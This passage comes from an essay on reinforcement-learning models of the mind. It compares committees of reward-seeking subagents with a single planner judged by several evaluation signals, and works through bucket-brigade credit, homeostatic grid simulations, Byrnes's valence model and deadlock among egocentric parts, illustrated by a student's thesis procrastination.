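| After very many evenings | 500 | 500 | 500 |

On the first evening every rule pays 10. The first two rules each get 10 back from the rule after them, and the writing rule gets 50. On the second evening the writing rule bids 14, so the opening rule pays 10 and collects 14. The credit reaches the sitting rule on the third evening. Eventually the writing rule bids the full 50 it earns. Grefenstette (1988) proved in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* that all the rules in such a chain settle at the same strength. Unlike the values on the bakery walk, these strengths don't shrink with distance from the reward, because the bucket brigade doesn't discount for delay.

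Credit still moves back only one step per repetition, as it did on the bakery walk. Holland's remedy is a rule that stays active throughout a plan. When someone drives home from work, her errands vary, but a general "going home" rule is active from the start until she arrives. This rule receives part of the final reward, and on the next trip it passes more credit back to the rule that started the trip. A "writing my thesis" rule could do the same for the student, but only after she had finished one thesis.

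The payments can also go to parasites, which are rules that signal to a paying rule without helping it. Holland argued that such rules would usually go broke. If one of the student's rules signals that the draft is open without opening it, the writing rule can't act, and the parasite has paid its bid for nothing. He mentioned a more interesting case, in which the parasite acts at the same moment as a useful rule, but left it aside. Suppose the student always tidies her pens while she opens the draft, and both rules send the signal that sets off writing. Under Holland's payment formula, the writing rule splits its bid equally between them. In the long run the tidying rule collects 25 an evening, and the opening rule settles at a strength of 250 instead of 500. According to *The Credit Assignment Problem*, parasites proved a hard problem because deciding which rules to pay is complicated and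 the rules are tiny fragments of thought.

The computer scientist Eric Baum later tried to solve it with property rights. In his system, one agent at a time owns the whole situation, and agents bid to buy it. The winner pays the previous owner, acts, keeps any reward, and sells the situation to the next bidder. A tidying agent would have to buy the evening at its market price and sell it in the same state, so it could expect no profit. The drawback is that only one agent can act at a time, whereas Holland designed the bucket brigade for many rules working in parallel.

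Researchers disagreed over whether to credit individual rules. Holland's followers did, in what became known as the Michigan approach. In the rival Pittsburgh approach, a whole list of rules gets one score, and the best lists are recombined to make new ones. Grefenstette compared two ways of crediting individual rules, the bucket brigade and profit sharing. In profit sharing, every rule that acted before a reward gets a share of it.

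He built a small example in which the bucket brigade goes wrong. One rule earns a reward of 1,000 in one situation and nothing in another. An earlier rule always leads to the situation with no reward, but it still receives the later rule's bid, which is high because that rule sometimes earns 1,000. The bucket brigade gave this earlier rule a strength of 644, against 300 for an alternative that reliably led to a reward of 300. Profit sharing rated the same two rules at 4 and 300. Over 1,000 rounds, the bucket brigade averaged 526 per round and profit sharing averaged 628, out of a possible 650.

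People could make the same mistake. Suppose the student's note-taking has often been followed by finished pages. Looking up another article leads to note-taking, so it gets some of the credit for those pages, even on evenings when the notes produce none. She could keep looking up articles for weeks because each search leads to note-taking, which was followed by finished pages in other circumstances.

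In a harder test, with eight decisions before each reward and a best possible score of 1,000, the bucket brigade averaged 468, profit sharing averaged 632, and a system that evaluated whole lists of rules averaged 724. Grefenstette's own system reached 943. It evaluated whole lists, used profit sharing to choose between rules, and used the bucket brigade only to find rules that belonged together. In *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered*, Wilson found that competition between bids didn't improve performance, though he warned that his simplified system might not behave like the standard one. Bidding is therefore a possible way to choose an action, but these experiments don't show that it works especially well.

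### Parts that know when to keep quiet

The rules in Holland's economy compete for one kind of reward, but the agents in *The general form of a Society of Mind based on Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of Humphrys's doctoral thesis, learn from different rewards. Each agent learns how good every action is for its own goal. It also learns a W-value, roughly what it would lose if the leading agent got its way, which determines how hard it competes in the present situation. The society then acts to minimise the worst unhappiness among its agents, which is the rule that sent the student to the café.

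An agent that loses nothing by the leader's choice sees its W-value fall and drops out. Suppose two agents have learned to lift the left leg, and one does it better. The clumsier agent does best by letting the other win. If damage removes the better one, the clumsier agent's W-value rises again and it takes over. Engineers would usually store such a skill once and let every part of the system use it. Humphrys accepts the duplication because it provides a backup.

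Specialists can also stay inactive until they are needed. Humphrys imagines a careless agent that does most of the work while others watch for disasters and step in only when one is close. An observer would see what looked like a single agent with a few odd hesitations, so smooth behaviour is weak evidence against a committee.

In an extended version, an agent can propose following another agent's choice instead of proposing a specific action. An exploring agent that could almost never win by itself might then win often because other agents support it. But if two agents each defer to the other, they can pass the decision back and forth forever, so Humphrys has to add rules against such loops.

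### Four needs on a grid

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) directly compared a committee with a single learner in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. They simulated a creature on a grid with four resources, such as food and water, in different places. The creature had an internal level for each resource. Each level started at 0.5, had a target of 5, and fell by 0.004 a step unless the creature was taking in the matching resource. The creature could see only the squares around it, so it had to find the resources and keep moving between them during a single life of 30,000 steps.

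The single learner was a neural network that estimated the value of moving in each of the four directions. The committee had four smaller networks, one per need, which together had about as many adjustable connections as the single network. All the networks received the same information about the surroundings and all four internal levels. The arbitrator added up the four estimates for each direction and usually picked the direction with the highest total.

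Reward came from getting closer to the ideal levels. For each network in the committee, the drive was the square of the shortfall in its own need, and the reward was the amount by which a step reduced it. Closing a gap from 2 to 1 thus brought 4 − 1 = 3. The single learner had one drive for all four needs:

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

where each d is a distance from the ideal level. With only one need off target, this gives the same reward of 3. But if a second need is 4 short, closing the first gap from 2 to 1 lowers D only from about 16.49 to 16.03, a reward of 0.46. The single learner's rewards therefore weren't the sum of the committee's. Dulberg and colleagues changed both the way the creature stored its values and the way its needs combined, and some of the committee's advantage may come from the second change.

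They measured how far the levels were from the ideal over the second half of the creature's life, and varied how long each learner moved at random at the start, from one step to 10,000. The single learner improved with more random exploration and needed the right amount of it. The committee hardly depended on random exploration. With only one random step, it did at least as well as the best single learners and reached stable levels sooner.

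Halfway through another test, they fixed one of the internal levels at 20, a value neither learner had seen. The single learner lost control of the other three levels and didn't clearly recover, while the committee kept them steady.

Dulberg and colleagues hypothesize that the committee explores as a by-product of disagreement. When the food network wins, it exploits what it knows and takes the water network to places that the water network would never have chosen. The water network learns what is there, so the same action serves as exploration for it. This explanation seems plausible, since the committee had little other reason to explore. They also think that a network with one need has fewer relevant things to learn, and that changes in the rest of the world disturb it less.

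The same four researchers developed the idea further in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). They suggest that the principles by which agents adapt to complex, changing environments may also explain the long tradition of describing people as "multiple selves". *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the field, summarises the result as greater efficiency in complex environments.

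### From simulated creatures to people

A simulation like this can show that separate credit helps a learner under stated conditions. That benefit could explain why minds would have evolved this way, but the simulation doesn't show that they did. Both learners used a discount factor of 0.5, which Dulberg and colleagues chose because it suited the single learner best. At that rate, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its size. The creatures could keep themselves fed, but a degree thirty days away would have had almost no influence on either kind of learner, so we can't conclude from the experiment whether a committee would help the student finish.

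The single learner was also weaker than the single-planner model. It had no model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and it received one combined reward that didn't show which need had improved. A planner with four evaluation signals would also keep the needs separate until it judged a plan, but the comparison didn't include one.

More recent work has borrowed the idea or debated it without rerunning the comparison. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes a single learner that found two resources in an unfamiliar environment and kept its internal state in balance. It had two needs rather than four, so its success fits the prediction by Dulberg and colleagues that a committee's advantage grows with the number of needs. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites their simulations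 as support for keeping objectives separate. But it concedes that having many drives doesn't by itself rule out a single reward, because a fixed formula can combine them into one number. The formula can even include weights that change with the context, if the context is treated as part of the situation.

Jang and Kim (2025), in *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants*, tested something closer to Sotala's weighted bids. They let five kinds of learner play 26 video games together, and changed the goals and the amount of chance in each game every 200,000 steps. No single kind of learner was best throughout. Their arbitrator gave more weight to whichever learners had recently made the smallest errors, and the group won 50.5 per cent of the comparisons, against 16.3 per cent for an established group method. The result supports weighting learners by past accuracy, but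 not the idea of a committee of subagents with separate interests, because all five learners received the same reward and their goals never conflicted.

Jang and Kim also discuss a "curse of diversity," in which members of a group can learn badly when most of their experience comes from actions that other members chose. They got better results by training each learner mainly on experience that it was likely to have produced itself. In the committee, however, the water network benefited from the exploration that other parts' choices produced. Whether a part gains from other parts' choices probably depends on how much it can learn from the resulting experience, and such learning is easy in a grid with four resources.

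A stronger test would start with people's behaviour. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* describes one method, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from people's actions the rewards they seem to be pursuing. Researchers can then train an artificial agent on those rewards and check whether it behaves as the people did. A good match would still not show whether the people had subagents or a single planner.

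## A single planner judged by several evaluation signals

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to help make future artificial intelligence safe, describes a single planner much stronger than the learner that lost to the committee on the grid. He presents the model as his current view and doesn't claim that neuroscientists agree on it.

### From thought to verdict

In Byrnes's model, a decision begins when the *thought generator*, roughly the cortex, settles on one of the thoughts a person could have. A "thought" here includes whatever she is seeing, remembering, planning or attempting. Her senses and knowledge limit which thoughts are possible. She can imagine a cat on her empty desk, but she can't think that she is looking at one. Suppose that at eight in the evening the student thinks of watching the series.

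A set of *thought assessors* then responds. Each has learned to predict one signal, such as a sweet taste, pain or tears, and Byrnes guesses that there are hundreds or thousands of them. An assessor can base its prediction on any feature of the thought. If somebody thinks of eating a sweet now, the sweetness assessor predicts the taste before she reaches for it. These predictions are the evaluation signals. Suppose the student's comfort assessor gives the series 5 and her esteem assessor gives it −3, the same numbers as the bids in the committee of two.

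The predictions go to the *steering subsystem*, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes determine most of its wiring, so it contains nothing about theses or television. It can still judge thoughts about them because the assessors convert each thought into a list of quantities it can process. The steering subsystem combines this list with its own information about hunger, pain and so on to produce a single score for the whole thought, which Byrnes calls its *valence*. The combination might be as simple as a weighted sum. With equal weights, the series gets a valence of 5 − 3 = 2.

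A strongly positive verdict keeps the thought active, so it can start to control the student's muscles and call up further thoughts. A strongly negative verdict removes the thought, and the thought generator produces another. One of the assessors predicts the verdict itself from experience with similar thoughts. The steering subsystem often uses this prediction as its verdict, but overrides it when better information is available. For example, a walk that the student has always enjoyed quickly loses its appeal if she has a stone in her shoe.

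If the series turns out to be dull, the comfort assessor corrects its prediction. The thought generator learns to produce thoughts that the assessors rate highly. Byrnes argues that the assessors and the generator need separate training, because a generator that could adjust its own assessors would make them rate every thought highly.

A single planner gives up the cinema when the esteem the student would lose by missing a deadline outweighs the comfort she would get from the film. The thought of going then gets a negative evaluation and begins to fade, and there is no comfort subagent to keep bidding for it.

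### One thought after another

Byrnes accepts that possibilities compete in parallel, much as in Sotala's account of the basal ganglia. But in Byrnes's model, this competition only helps determine which thought comes next. A person can consider only one whole plan at a time, because a thought such as "I will go to the café" involves nearly every part of the cortex, and "I will go to the gym" would need many of the same neurons in a different pattern.

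Byrnes imagines a fish swimming home to its cave. At a fork in the kelp, it sees the way to a reef where it often feeds, and for perhaps a quarter of a second it thinks of going there. If that thought is judged worse than the thought of going to the cave, the earlier thought returns and the fish swims on, perhaps with a slight twitch to the right. If it is judged better, the fish turns. Byrnes finds support in recordings from rats that seem to imagine one route and then the other at a fork in a maze.

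Suppose the student thinks of the desk after thinking of the series. Her assessors give the desk −1 for comfort and 4 for esteem, a total of 3 against 2 for the series, so she gets up and works. A committee that added its bids would also have sent her to the desk. But with a single planner, she works only if the desk occurs to her. Otherwise she chooses the series because she has considered nothing else.

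### Preferences over thoughts

Byrnes argues that people can only prefer one thought to another, whereas most theories of choice assume that they have preferences about how the world turns out. A future state of the world is far too complicated to fit in anyone's head, so each thought includes only some aspects of it.

The student can therefore be both drawn to her thesis and repelled by it without having two parts that disagree. When she pictures the degree, the assessors give 6 for esteem and 0 for comfort, for a total of 6, and the thesis attracts her. When she pictures the next page, with a table that doesn't add up, they give 1 for esteem and −3 for comfort, for a total of −2, and she drops the thought. Both thoughts are about the same thesis, and finishing it requires that page. She is sincere both when she tells a friend over lunch that she wants to finish and when she closes the file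 at eight.

Byrnes thinks it is reasonable to describe such conflicting preferences as subagents, because a person can work backwards from either one to a plan. But on his account, the same thought generator makes both plans.

A single thought can also contain both the effort and its purpose. Byrnes used this point to answer a reader who wondered how anyone could choose an unpleasant act for the sake of a distant reward. The thought "I'm going to the gym so that I can get fit" includes getting fit, so it can be judged favorably right away. The student might likewise think of writing the page to get her degree. If this thought scores 5 for esteem and −3 for comfort, its total is 2 and she starts writing. Presumably she could still stop writing later, because the table may take up all her attention and she may no longer be thinking about the degree.

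The assessors judge a thought by what they predict now, which may be far from the reward that would follow. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, knows it would give him intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him mostly indifferent because reading about a drug teaches the assessors very little. The student has only heard what it is like to finish a thesis, so her score of 6 for esteem may be much too low.

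If people's preferences are over thoughts, they can also be circular. In an example Byrnes made up, someone can win five lovely plates, the same five plus ten ugly ones, or five passable plates. She may prefer the fifteen to the five lovely ones because she gets more plates, the five passable ones to the fifteen because their average quality is higher, and the five lovely ones to the five passable ones for the same reason. A reader objected that nobody should give up five lovely plates for five passable ones, whatever else is in the set. Byrnes replied that many people would see the fifteen as one chipped and ugly set and wouldn't think of splitting it up. As far as he knows, nobody has run this exact experiment. He expects people who notice that their preferences are circular to correct them.

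The explanation of the student's conflict has the same weakness as Sotala's adjustable weights. It can fit whatever she does, by assuming afterwards that she pictured the degree if she worked and the page if she didn't. To test it, researchers would need independent evidence of what she pictured. They could ask her at random moments during the evening, or tell her what to picture and see whether her choice changes.

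### Urges and considered aims

Some conflicts seem less even than the student's. A person on hunger strike for freedom may feel that her hunger is an intruder, while the wish for freedom is really hers. Byrnes thinks it is a mistake to assign the hunger to the steering subsystem and the wish for freedom to the cortex, and to treat them as two agents. The thought generator can't hold on to a thought that the steering subsystem rejects, and the steering subsystem doesn't understand the world or have goals for the future. He compares them to two gears in one machine.

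He also argues that both desires come from innate drives. If the striker values freedom because it leads to something else, one can ask why she values that rather than, say, ironing banknotes. Eventually something has to feel good or bad for no further reason, and Byrnes thinks only an innate drive can make it feel that way. This may be right, but it doesn't count against committee models, because each subagent could have its own innate reward.

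The hunger striker might give away her food or announce her strike in public to commit herself to it, but her hunger is unlikely to lead her to take similar steps against the strike. This asymmetry is harder to explain. Byrnes's explanation, which he has rewritten several times, is that planning one's own conduct brings to mind how one looks to other people, so pride tends to support the plan.

### Does one action require one reward?

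One reader suggested to Byrnes that evolution might have given people several separate value systems, such as an old one that rewards sugar and a later one that rewards status. Byrnes answered with an argument that doesn't depend on details of the brain:

1. A person choosing between the sofa and the gym can do only one of them.
2. So something in her brain has to settle which it will be.
3. To do so, it has to weigh all the considerations against one another.
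4. A single reward signal can do this, and Byrnes has heard of no other solution that makes sense to him.

Byrnes asked whether even a bacterium could seek food and avoid toxins without combining them into one measure of how well it is doing. Some bacteria swim straight and occasionally tumble into a new direction, tumbling less often when conditions are improving. He suspects that food, toxins and temperature all feed into one such measure, though he calls this speculation.

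The third step isn't strictly true. Two subagents could take turns, with comfort deciding on even days and esteem on odd ones, and the person would still do one thing at a time. But comfort would then be in charge on some evenings before a deadline, so a mind that weighs its considerations would probably do better. The argument is therefore a fairly convincing case for weighing.

It is a weaker argument for a single reward, because evaluators can share a choice of action without sharing a reward. An agent uses a verdict to choose an action and a reward to learn from it afterwards. In the simulation by Dulberg and colleagues, the committee chose actions by a single total, but each network learned only from the reward for its own need. The bacterium could similarly combine signals about food and toxins without any reward, with one sensor lowering its rate of tumbling and another raising it.

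Byrnes's valence both selects the present thought and trains the thought generator in which thoughts to produce. The brain may work this way, but showing that it does requires evidence about learning, and the need to choose one action isn't such evidence. Byrnes comes close to granting the point when he says one could view the assessor for food as an independent value system "of sorts", although he finds that description misleading in some ways.

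His argument that a single reward needn't make a person single-minded is stronger. Suppose a person's reward is the natural logarithm of the hours she spends eating plus the natural logarithm of the hours she spends with friends, and she has ten hours. Nine hours of eating and one with friends give 2.20 + 0 = 2.20, whereas five of each give 1.61 + 1.61 = 3.22. She does best by dividing her time because each further hour of the same activity adds less. An observer who sees her switch between eating and spending time with friends therefore can't conclude that two subagents are taking turns.

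### Separate values for changing needs

The weights in the verdict can change quickly. Byrnes gives the example of a person who is very nauseous, for whom even planning to eat cake becomes unpleasant. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, provide a precise account of such changes. They assume that the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward, such as food or water, and corrects it by a separate prediction error, much as the parts of a committee do. When the animal has to judge a situation, it multiplies each value by its present need and adds up the results:

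V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

If V₁ is the value for food and V₂ the value for water, the weights m₁ and m₂ are hunger and thirst. Suppose the student stands at a corner. One step to the left is a bakery, where she can get 10 units of food and 2 of water. One step to the right is a fountain with 8 units of water. She has been to both often, and γ is 0.9, so her food value for turning left is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The other values follow in the same way:

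| | Left, to the bakery | Right, to the fountain |
|---|---|---|
| Food value | 9 | 0 |
| Water value | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Total when hungry (food × 1, water × 0.2) | 9.36 | 1.44 |
| Total when thirsty (food × 0.1, water × 1) | 2.7 | 7.2 |

When she is hungry, she turns left at the corner, but when a large, salty bun has made her thirsty, she turns right. Only the weights have changed, and she has learned nothing new about either place. A learner that had stored just the totals from its hungry days would still have 9.36 for left and 1.44 for right, so it would go back to the bakery. Disappointing trips would lower the total for left only to 2.7, which is still more than 1.44, so it would keep turning left until it happened to try the fountain while thirsty.

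If the weights never changed, it would make no difference whether she stored the values separately. Each weight multiplies every reward of its kind, present and future, so she could equally well weight the rewards first and learn one value from their sum:

V = m₁(r₁ + γr₁′ + …) + m₂(r₂ + γr₂′ + …)

The marks stand for the next step, and the two brackets are the separate values. This equality also requires both values to share a discount factor, γ. Millidge and colleagues note that people discount money much more slowly than food or water. Their model can give each kind of reward its own γ, but then they can no longer show that it matches a single learner.

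They apply the model to a well-known experiment with rats. The rats learned that one lever signalled sugar solution and another signalled extremely unpleasant salt water. The experimenters then gave them an injection that mimics severe salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, before tasting the salt in this new state. If the model's weight for salt is the ideal salt level minus the present one, it is negative when the rats have too much salt and positive when they have too little. With a learned salt value of 5, changing the weight from −1 to +1 raises the lever's total from −5 to +5.

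A single learner might try to do the same by treating salt deprivation as part of its situation and learning a separate value for the salt lever when deprived. But an ordinary learner of this kind has to experience deprivation before it can learn that value, and the rats had no such experience.

The experiment doesn't establish that rats store values in this way. Millidge and colleagues don't rule out that the rats used a model of the world to foresee the salt. Byrnes has another explanation. The rats have learned to guess that the lever is bad, but the steering subsystem overrides that guess because an assessor predicts salt and the body lacks it. A change of need also may not always revalue everything at once. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), also by Byrnes, compares the salt result with another result that seems to contradict it.

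Needs may affect learning as well as choice. In one experiment, fish chose a stimulus over an equally palatable alternative more often if they had first met it when hungry rather than full. Millidge and colleagues therefore have a second version of their model, which multiplies each prediction error by the current need. In this version, an animal learns little about food while it is full.

Separate values don't take much memory. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three kinds of object, the model had to store 36 × 3 = 108 numbers. The successor representation, an alternative method, stores how much each square leads to every other, which takes 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers. The two methods did about equally well when the experimenters changed which object was valuable, and both beat a learner with one value per square. But a model with separate values can only revalue kinds of reward that it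 has tracked from the start. It could account for the student's changing wish for esteem only if those kinds include esteem or something that stands for it. Millidge and colleagues think they may include social rewards, but leave the full list to future research.

### When an assessor deserves the name of subagent

*Reward Bases* and the committee both use separate prediction errors, so the student can have separate values for comfort and esteem under either model. If her options are fixed and the arbitrator adds the bids, a bid of 5 from a comfort subagent has the same effect as a score of 5 from a comfort assessor.

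The difference appears when she has to come up with the options. An assessor only scores what the thought generator produces. If the esteem assessor predicts a loss of 5 and the loss follows, its error is zero and it learns nothing, even though the evening lowered her esteem. An esteem subagent that could propose options would learn to suggest the desk or a call to the supervisor, because these had raised her esteem before.

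Some assessors do affect behaviour directly. Byrnes once had a boss who yelled at him, and he started to cry although he badly wanted not to. An assessor had predicted that the situation called for crying, and the steering subsystem produced the tears. The assessor isn't a subagent, even though it seemed to act against the rest of him, because it can produce only one response and doesn't try others to find out which work best.

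Needs can also influence what a person thinks about. A bad itch makes it hard to think about anything else, and Byrnes's model allows for such involuntary attention. An itch that only holds attention is still closer to a drive than to a subagent. But suppose the student's need for comfort brought the series to mind on one evening and the fridge on another, depending on which had recently brought more comfort, and that this tendency didn't weaken when her esteem suffered. The need would then push for actions based on its own objective and credit, which would make it a subagent even if the same thought generator worked out all the details.

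### A planner among instincts

The mind could also be a mixture of a committee and a single planner, in which one part plans and competes with others that don't. Scott Alexander sketches such a view in *Willpower, Human and Machine*. Simple organisms evolved fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light. Animals later evolved drives and had to find ways to satisfy them. When Alexander is hungry, for example, he can work out that he should open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese, without having an instinct to do so.

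In this account, the person identifies with a planning module that pursues abstract, long-term goals and struggles against lower-level instincts. Which one wins depends partly on fixed rules and partly on which has been better at getting reinforced in the past. In a mind that first learns by reflex, the planning module is worse than the instincts at most things when it appears, so the mind should favour the instincts at first and give the planner more influence as it improves.

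In Alexander's view, success strengthens the planner as a whole, whereas in Byrnes's model good verdicts strengthen particular thoughts. If the student's plans for exercise and saving money have failed, Alexander's view implies that her thesis plan will also have less force, even if it is good. Byrnes could explain the same result by saying that her earlier failures have lowered the verdict on any thought of the form "I will stick to a schedule". To tell the explanations apart, we would have to find out whether a failed plan weakens only the plans that resemble it.

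The mixed view easily explains why the hunger striker's two desires are so unequally matched. Only one of them can plan, so only that one can lead the striker to give away the food in advance. The view has more trouble explaining the ex-smoker who works out an elaborate way to get cigarettes. If instincts can't plan, the planner must have worked out how to get the cigarettes, so it can't always serve the long-term goal.

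Alexander is doubtful too, writing "I don't know how true this story is". He wonders whether the self that exerts willpower is the same as the conscious self, since he can consciously feel the desire to binge on Doritos while trying to resist it.

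## Where the committee and the planner choose differently

A subagent that looks ahead has to guess which subagent will control later choices. This guess enters the committee's prediction error as Vᵢ(next), but the student's evenings have so far been simple enough that we could ignore it. The easiest guess for a subagent is that it will control every later choice itself. If every subagent guesses this, a committee can choose differently from a planner with the same rewards, and it may never choose at all.

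Suppose the student has a fourth option on the evening when comfort bid −1 for the desk, 5 for the series and 1 for the café, while esteem bid 4, −3 and 0. She can potter about tonight for no reward and face the same choice tomorrow. Comfort expects to pick the series tomorrow and get 5, while esteem expects to pick the desk and get 4. Together they value tomorrow evening at 9, so with γ = 0.9 they value pottering at 8.1, far more than the 3 for working tonight. But the student can't spend tomorrow evening both on the sofa and at the desk. Her best possible total tomorrow is 3, so pottering is worth only 2.7, and a planner would send her to the desk tonight. Under the committee she potters tonight, and she will do the same tomorrow because the values will be the same.

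### A sum of maxima

Let b stand for any action open to her in the next situation. A planner that considers every option values her present action at

r + γ × max [Q₁(b) + Q₂(b) + …]

and the committee values it at

r + γ × [max Q₁(b) + max Q₂(b) + …]

Here r is the parts' total reward at this step, and "max" takes the highest value over all b. The planner adds up the parts' interests and then looks for the best action, whereas in the committee each part looks for its own best action and the arbitrator adds up the results.

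The committee's figure is never lower than the planner's. Each part's favourite action is worth at least as much to that part as the action the planner picks, so the values of the favourites add up to at least the planner's total. The figures are equal only if a single action is best for every part. The committee therefore overrates situations in which its parts disagree, and the error grows with the disagreement. For the student's evening, the committee's figure is too high by 9 − 3 = 6 units.

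*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) derives this result for artificial learners. It calls parts *egocentric* if they evaluate actions as if they will be in charge, and shows that a committee of such parts can get stuck.

### Waiting for ever

Their smallest example has two goals, of which the learner can reach only one. Suppose the student has won a grant that pays for a single trip. A conference is worth 1 unit to esteem and nothing to comfort, and a week by the sea is worth 1 unit to comfort and nothing to esteem. She can fill in the form today or wait until tomorrow, with no deadline. Choosing either trip today scores 1 + 0 = 1. If she waits, each part expects its own trip a day later, at a value of 0.9, so waiting scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. She therefore waits, and does the same every day after that for the same reason.

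She doesn't learn from waiting, because no part ever has a negative prediction error. After a day of waiting, esteem has received no reward, but its value estimate for tomorrow is still 1, so its prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0.

The committee would wait even if it valued the two trips unequally. If the sea is worth only 0.8, waiting still scores 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 against 1 for the conference. So the case differs from the similar puzzle of Buridan's ass, in which a donkey dies because it is equally hungry and thirsty and can't decide between food and water. Tossing a coin between the trips wouldn't help, since the committee rates waiting above both.

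The less attractive trip doesn't have to be good to stop the student from booking. If the sea is worth 0.1, waiting scores 0.99, just below the conference's 1, and she books the conference. If the sea is worth 0.2, waiting scores 1.08 and she books nothing. Improving the trip she would have turned down stops her from taking the other one, which would never happen with an ideal planner. Researchers could look for this pattern in people. A planner that needed time to compare the trips would also delay, but mostly when their values were much closer than 1 and 0.2.

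Laroche and colleagues point out that a deadlocked learner can also keep moving among situations of this kind without ever reaching a goal. The student might compare hotels on Monday and read about the speakers on Tuesday, and still not fill in the form.

Their example with three goals involves movement. A creature on a grid has a wall to the south and a fruit two steps away in each of the other directions. Each fruit is worth 1 to a part of its own, and a step towards one fruit is a step away from the other two. If the creature walks into the wall, it stays where it is, and each part expects to have its fruit one step later than it could have done. That gives 3γ². If the creature moves towards a fruit, one part expects its fruit on the second step and the other two expect theirs on the fourth, which gives γ + 2γ³. The wall wins whenever γ lies between 0.5 and 1:

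| | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk into the wall | 0.48 | 2.43 |
| Go towards a fruit | 0.53 | 2.36 |

With γ = 0.9, a planner would collect the fruits on the second, sixth and tenth steps, for a value of 0.90 + 0.59 + 0.39 = 1.88. The committee's estimate for walking into the wall is higher than any value the creature can achieve.

Both deadlocks require γ to exceed 0.5. At a low γ, every part loses so much by waiting that even a one-sided action is better. Far-sighted parts lose little by waiting, so they deadlock more readily. Short-sightedness alone may therefore not explain unfinished plans, since making every part of the student more patient could leave her less able to act. Neither deadlock occurs at γ = 0.5, the value used for the committee in the simulations by Dulberg and colleagues.

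Laroche and colleagues also prove that a committee does not deadlock if the learner can undo every move, no reward is negative, and γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four directions to move in, the limit is 1/3. This limit is conservative, since the creature among the fruits avoids deadlock for γ up to 0.5.

A committee also avoids deadlock at any γ if no action ever leaves any part worse off than losing a turn would. Suppose the grant paid for both trips, one after the other. Going to the conference today would then score 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, against 1.8 for waiting, so the student would go. Most household chores meet this condition. Washing up, for example, delays the laundry but doesn't undo it.

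### Parts that expect to be overruled

The obvious remedy is for each subagent to learn without assuming that it will choose the later actions itself. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that a committee that adds up its subagents' bids falls short of the best overall policy if each subagent uses Q-learning, which values the next situation by the best action for that subagent. The committee reaches the best policy if each subagent uses Sarsa, which values the next situation by the action that the whole committee takes there.

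The student's travel form shows why. Under Sarsa, the esteem part's estimate for tomorrow assumes that she will wait again, so it is 0.9 instead of 1. Its prediction error is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09, and comfort has the same error. If each part corrects half of its error every day, the total value of waiting falls by a twentieth each day, from 1.8 to 0.97 after twelve days. A trip then scores higher than waiting, and she fills in the form. Each part's value for waiting falls only because its own trip hasn't happened, and neither part has learned to value the other's trip.

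The committee is equivalent to a single planner only under fairly strict conditions. The reward for the whole person has to be a sum of the parts' rewards, with fixed weights. The parts have to measure reward in comparable units and share a discount factor (different discount factors cause a separate problem, in which a choice reverses as a reward gets closer). Each part also has to have enough information to predict what the committee will do.

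That last condition can greatly increase the number of states a part must distinguish. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. A single learner has to distinguish 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 arrangements of rabbit, food and wolf. A food part that ignores the wolf has to distinguish only 625, but it can't predict when the rabbit will stop looking for food and flee. Russell and Zimdars note that in some cases the parts need much less information than the whole, though evidently not in all.

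Laroche and colleagues compare egocentric parts with two alternatives. An *agnostic* part expects all future actions to be equally likely, as if somebody were going to pick them at random. An *empathic* part expects whatever the arbitrator would choose, much like the subagents that learn by Sarsa. With γ = 0.9, the three kinds of part value the student's options like this:

| | Wait | Conference | Sea |
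|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric parts | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Agnostic parts | 0.86 | 1 | 1 |
| Empathic parts | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Planner | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Agnostic parts never cause this sort of deadlock, but they are too cautious. On a narrow bridge where two of the four directions lead over the edge, an agnostic part expects a one-half chance of falling at every step, so it bids against crossing even if the committee would walk straight. Empathic parts make exactly the same choices as the planner if they all see the whole situation. If they see only some of it, they have to guess what the arbitrator will do, and there is no longer a proof that their learning converges.

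Laroche and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice using Pac-Boy, a simple maze game with 76 positions. At the start, 75 of the positions each had an even chance of holding a fruit. Pac-Boy gained 1 point for each fruit and lost 10 for each contact with either of two wandering ghosts. The committee had one part for each possible fruit, and each part received only Pac-Boy's position and whether its own fruit was still there. A game ended when no fruit was left or after 300 steps.

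With egocentric parts and γ = 0.9, Pac-Boy went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there, moving only when a ghost came too close. With egocentric parts and γ = 0.4, it played almost perfectly. With agnostic parts at 0.9, it avoided even distant ghosts so strongly that it rarely finished the fruit. Empathic parts at 0.9 did nearly as well as egocentric parts at 0.4, although they observed too little for the proof to apply. They also had some trouble with the last few fruits.

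The short-sighted committee even learned slightly faster than the empathic one and finished its games about 20 turns sooner. But the task suited it, because going to the nearest fruit is close to the best route through a maze full of fruit. Writing a thesis offers no such rewards along the way. At γ = 0.4, a reward ten steps away counts for about a ten-thousandth of its size, so a little noise is enough to hide it. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the empathic committee did better than the short-sighted one, even when the empathic committee's noise had a hundred times the variance.

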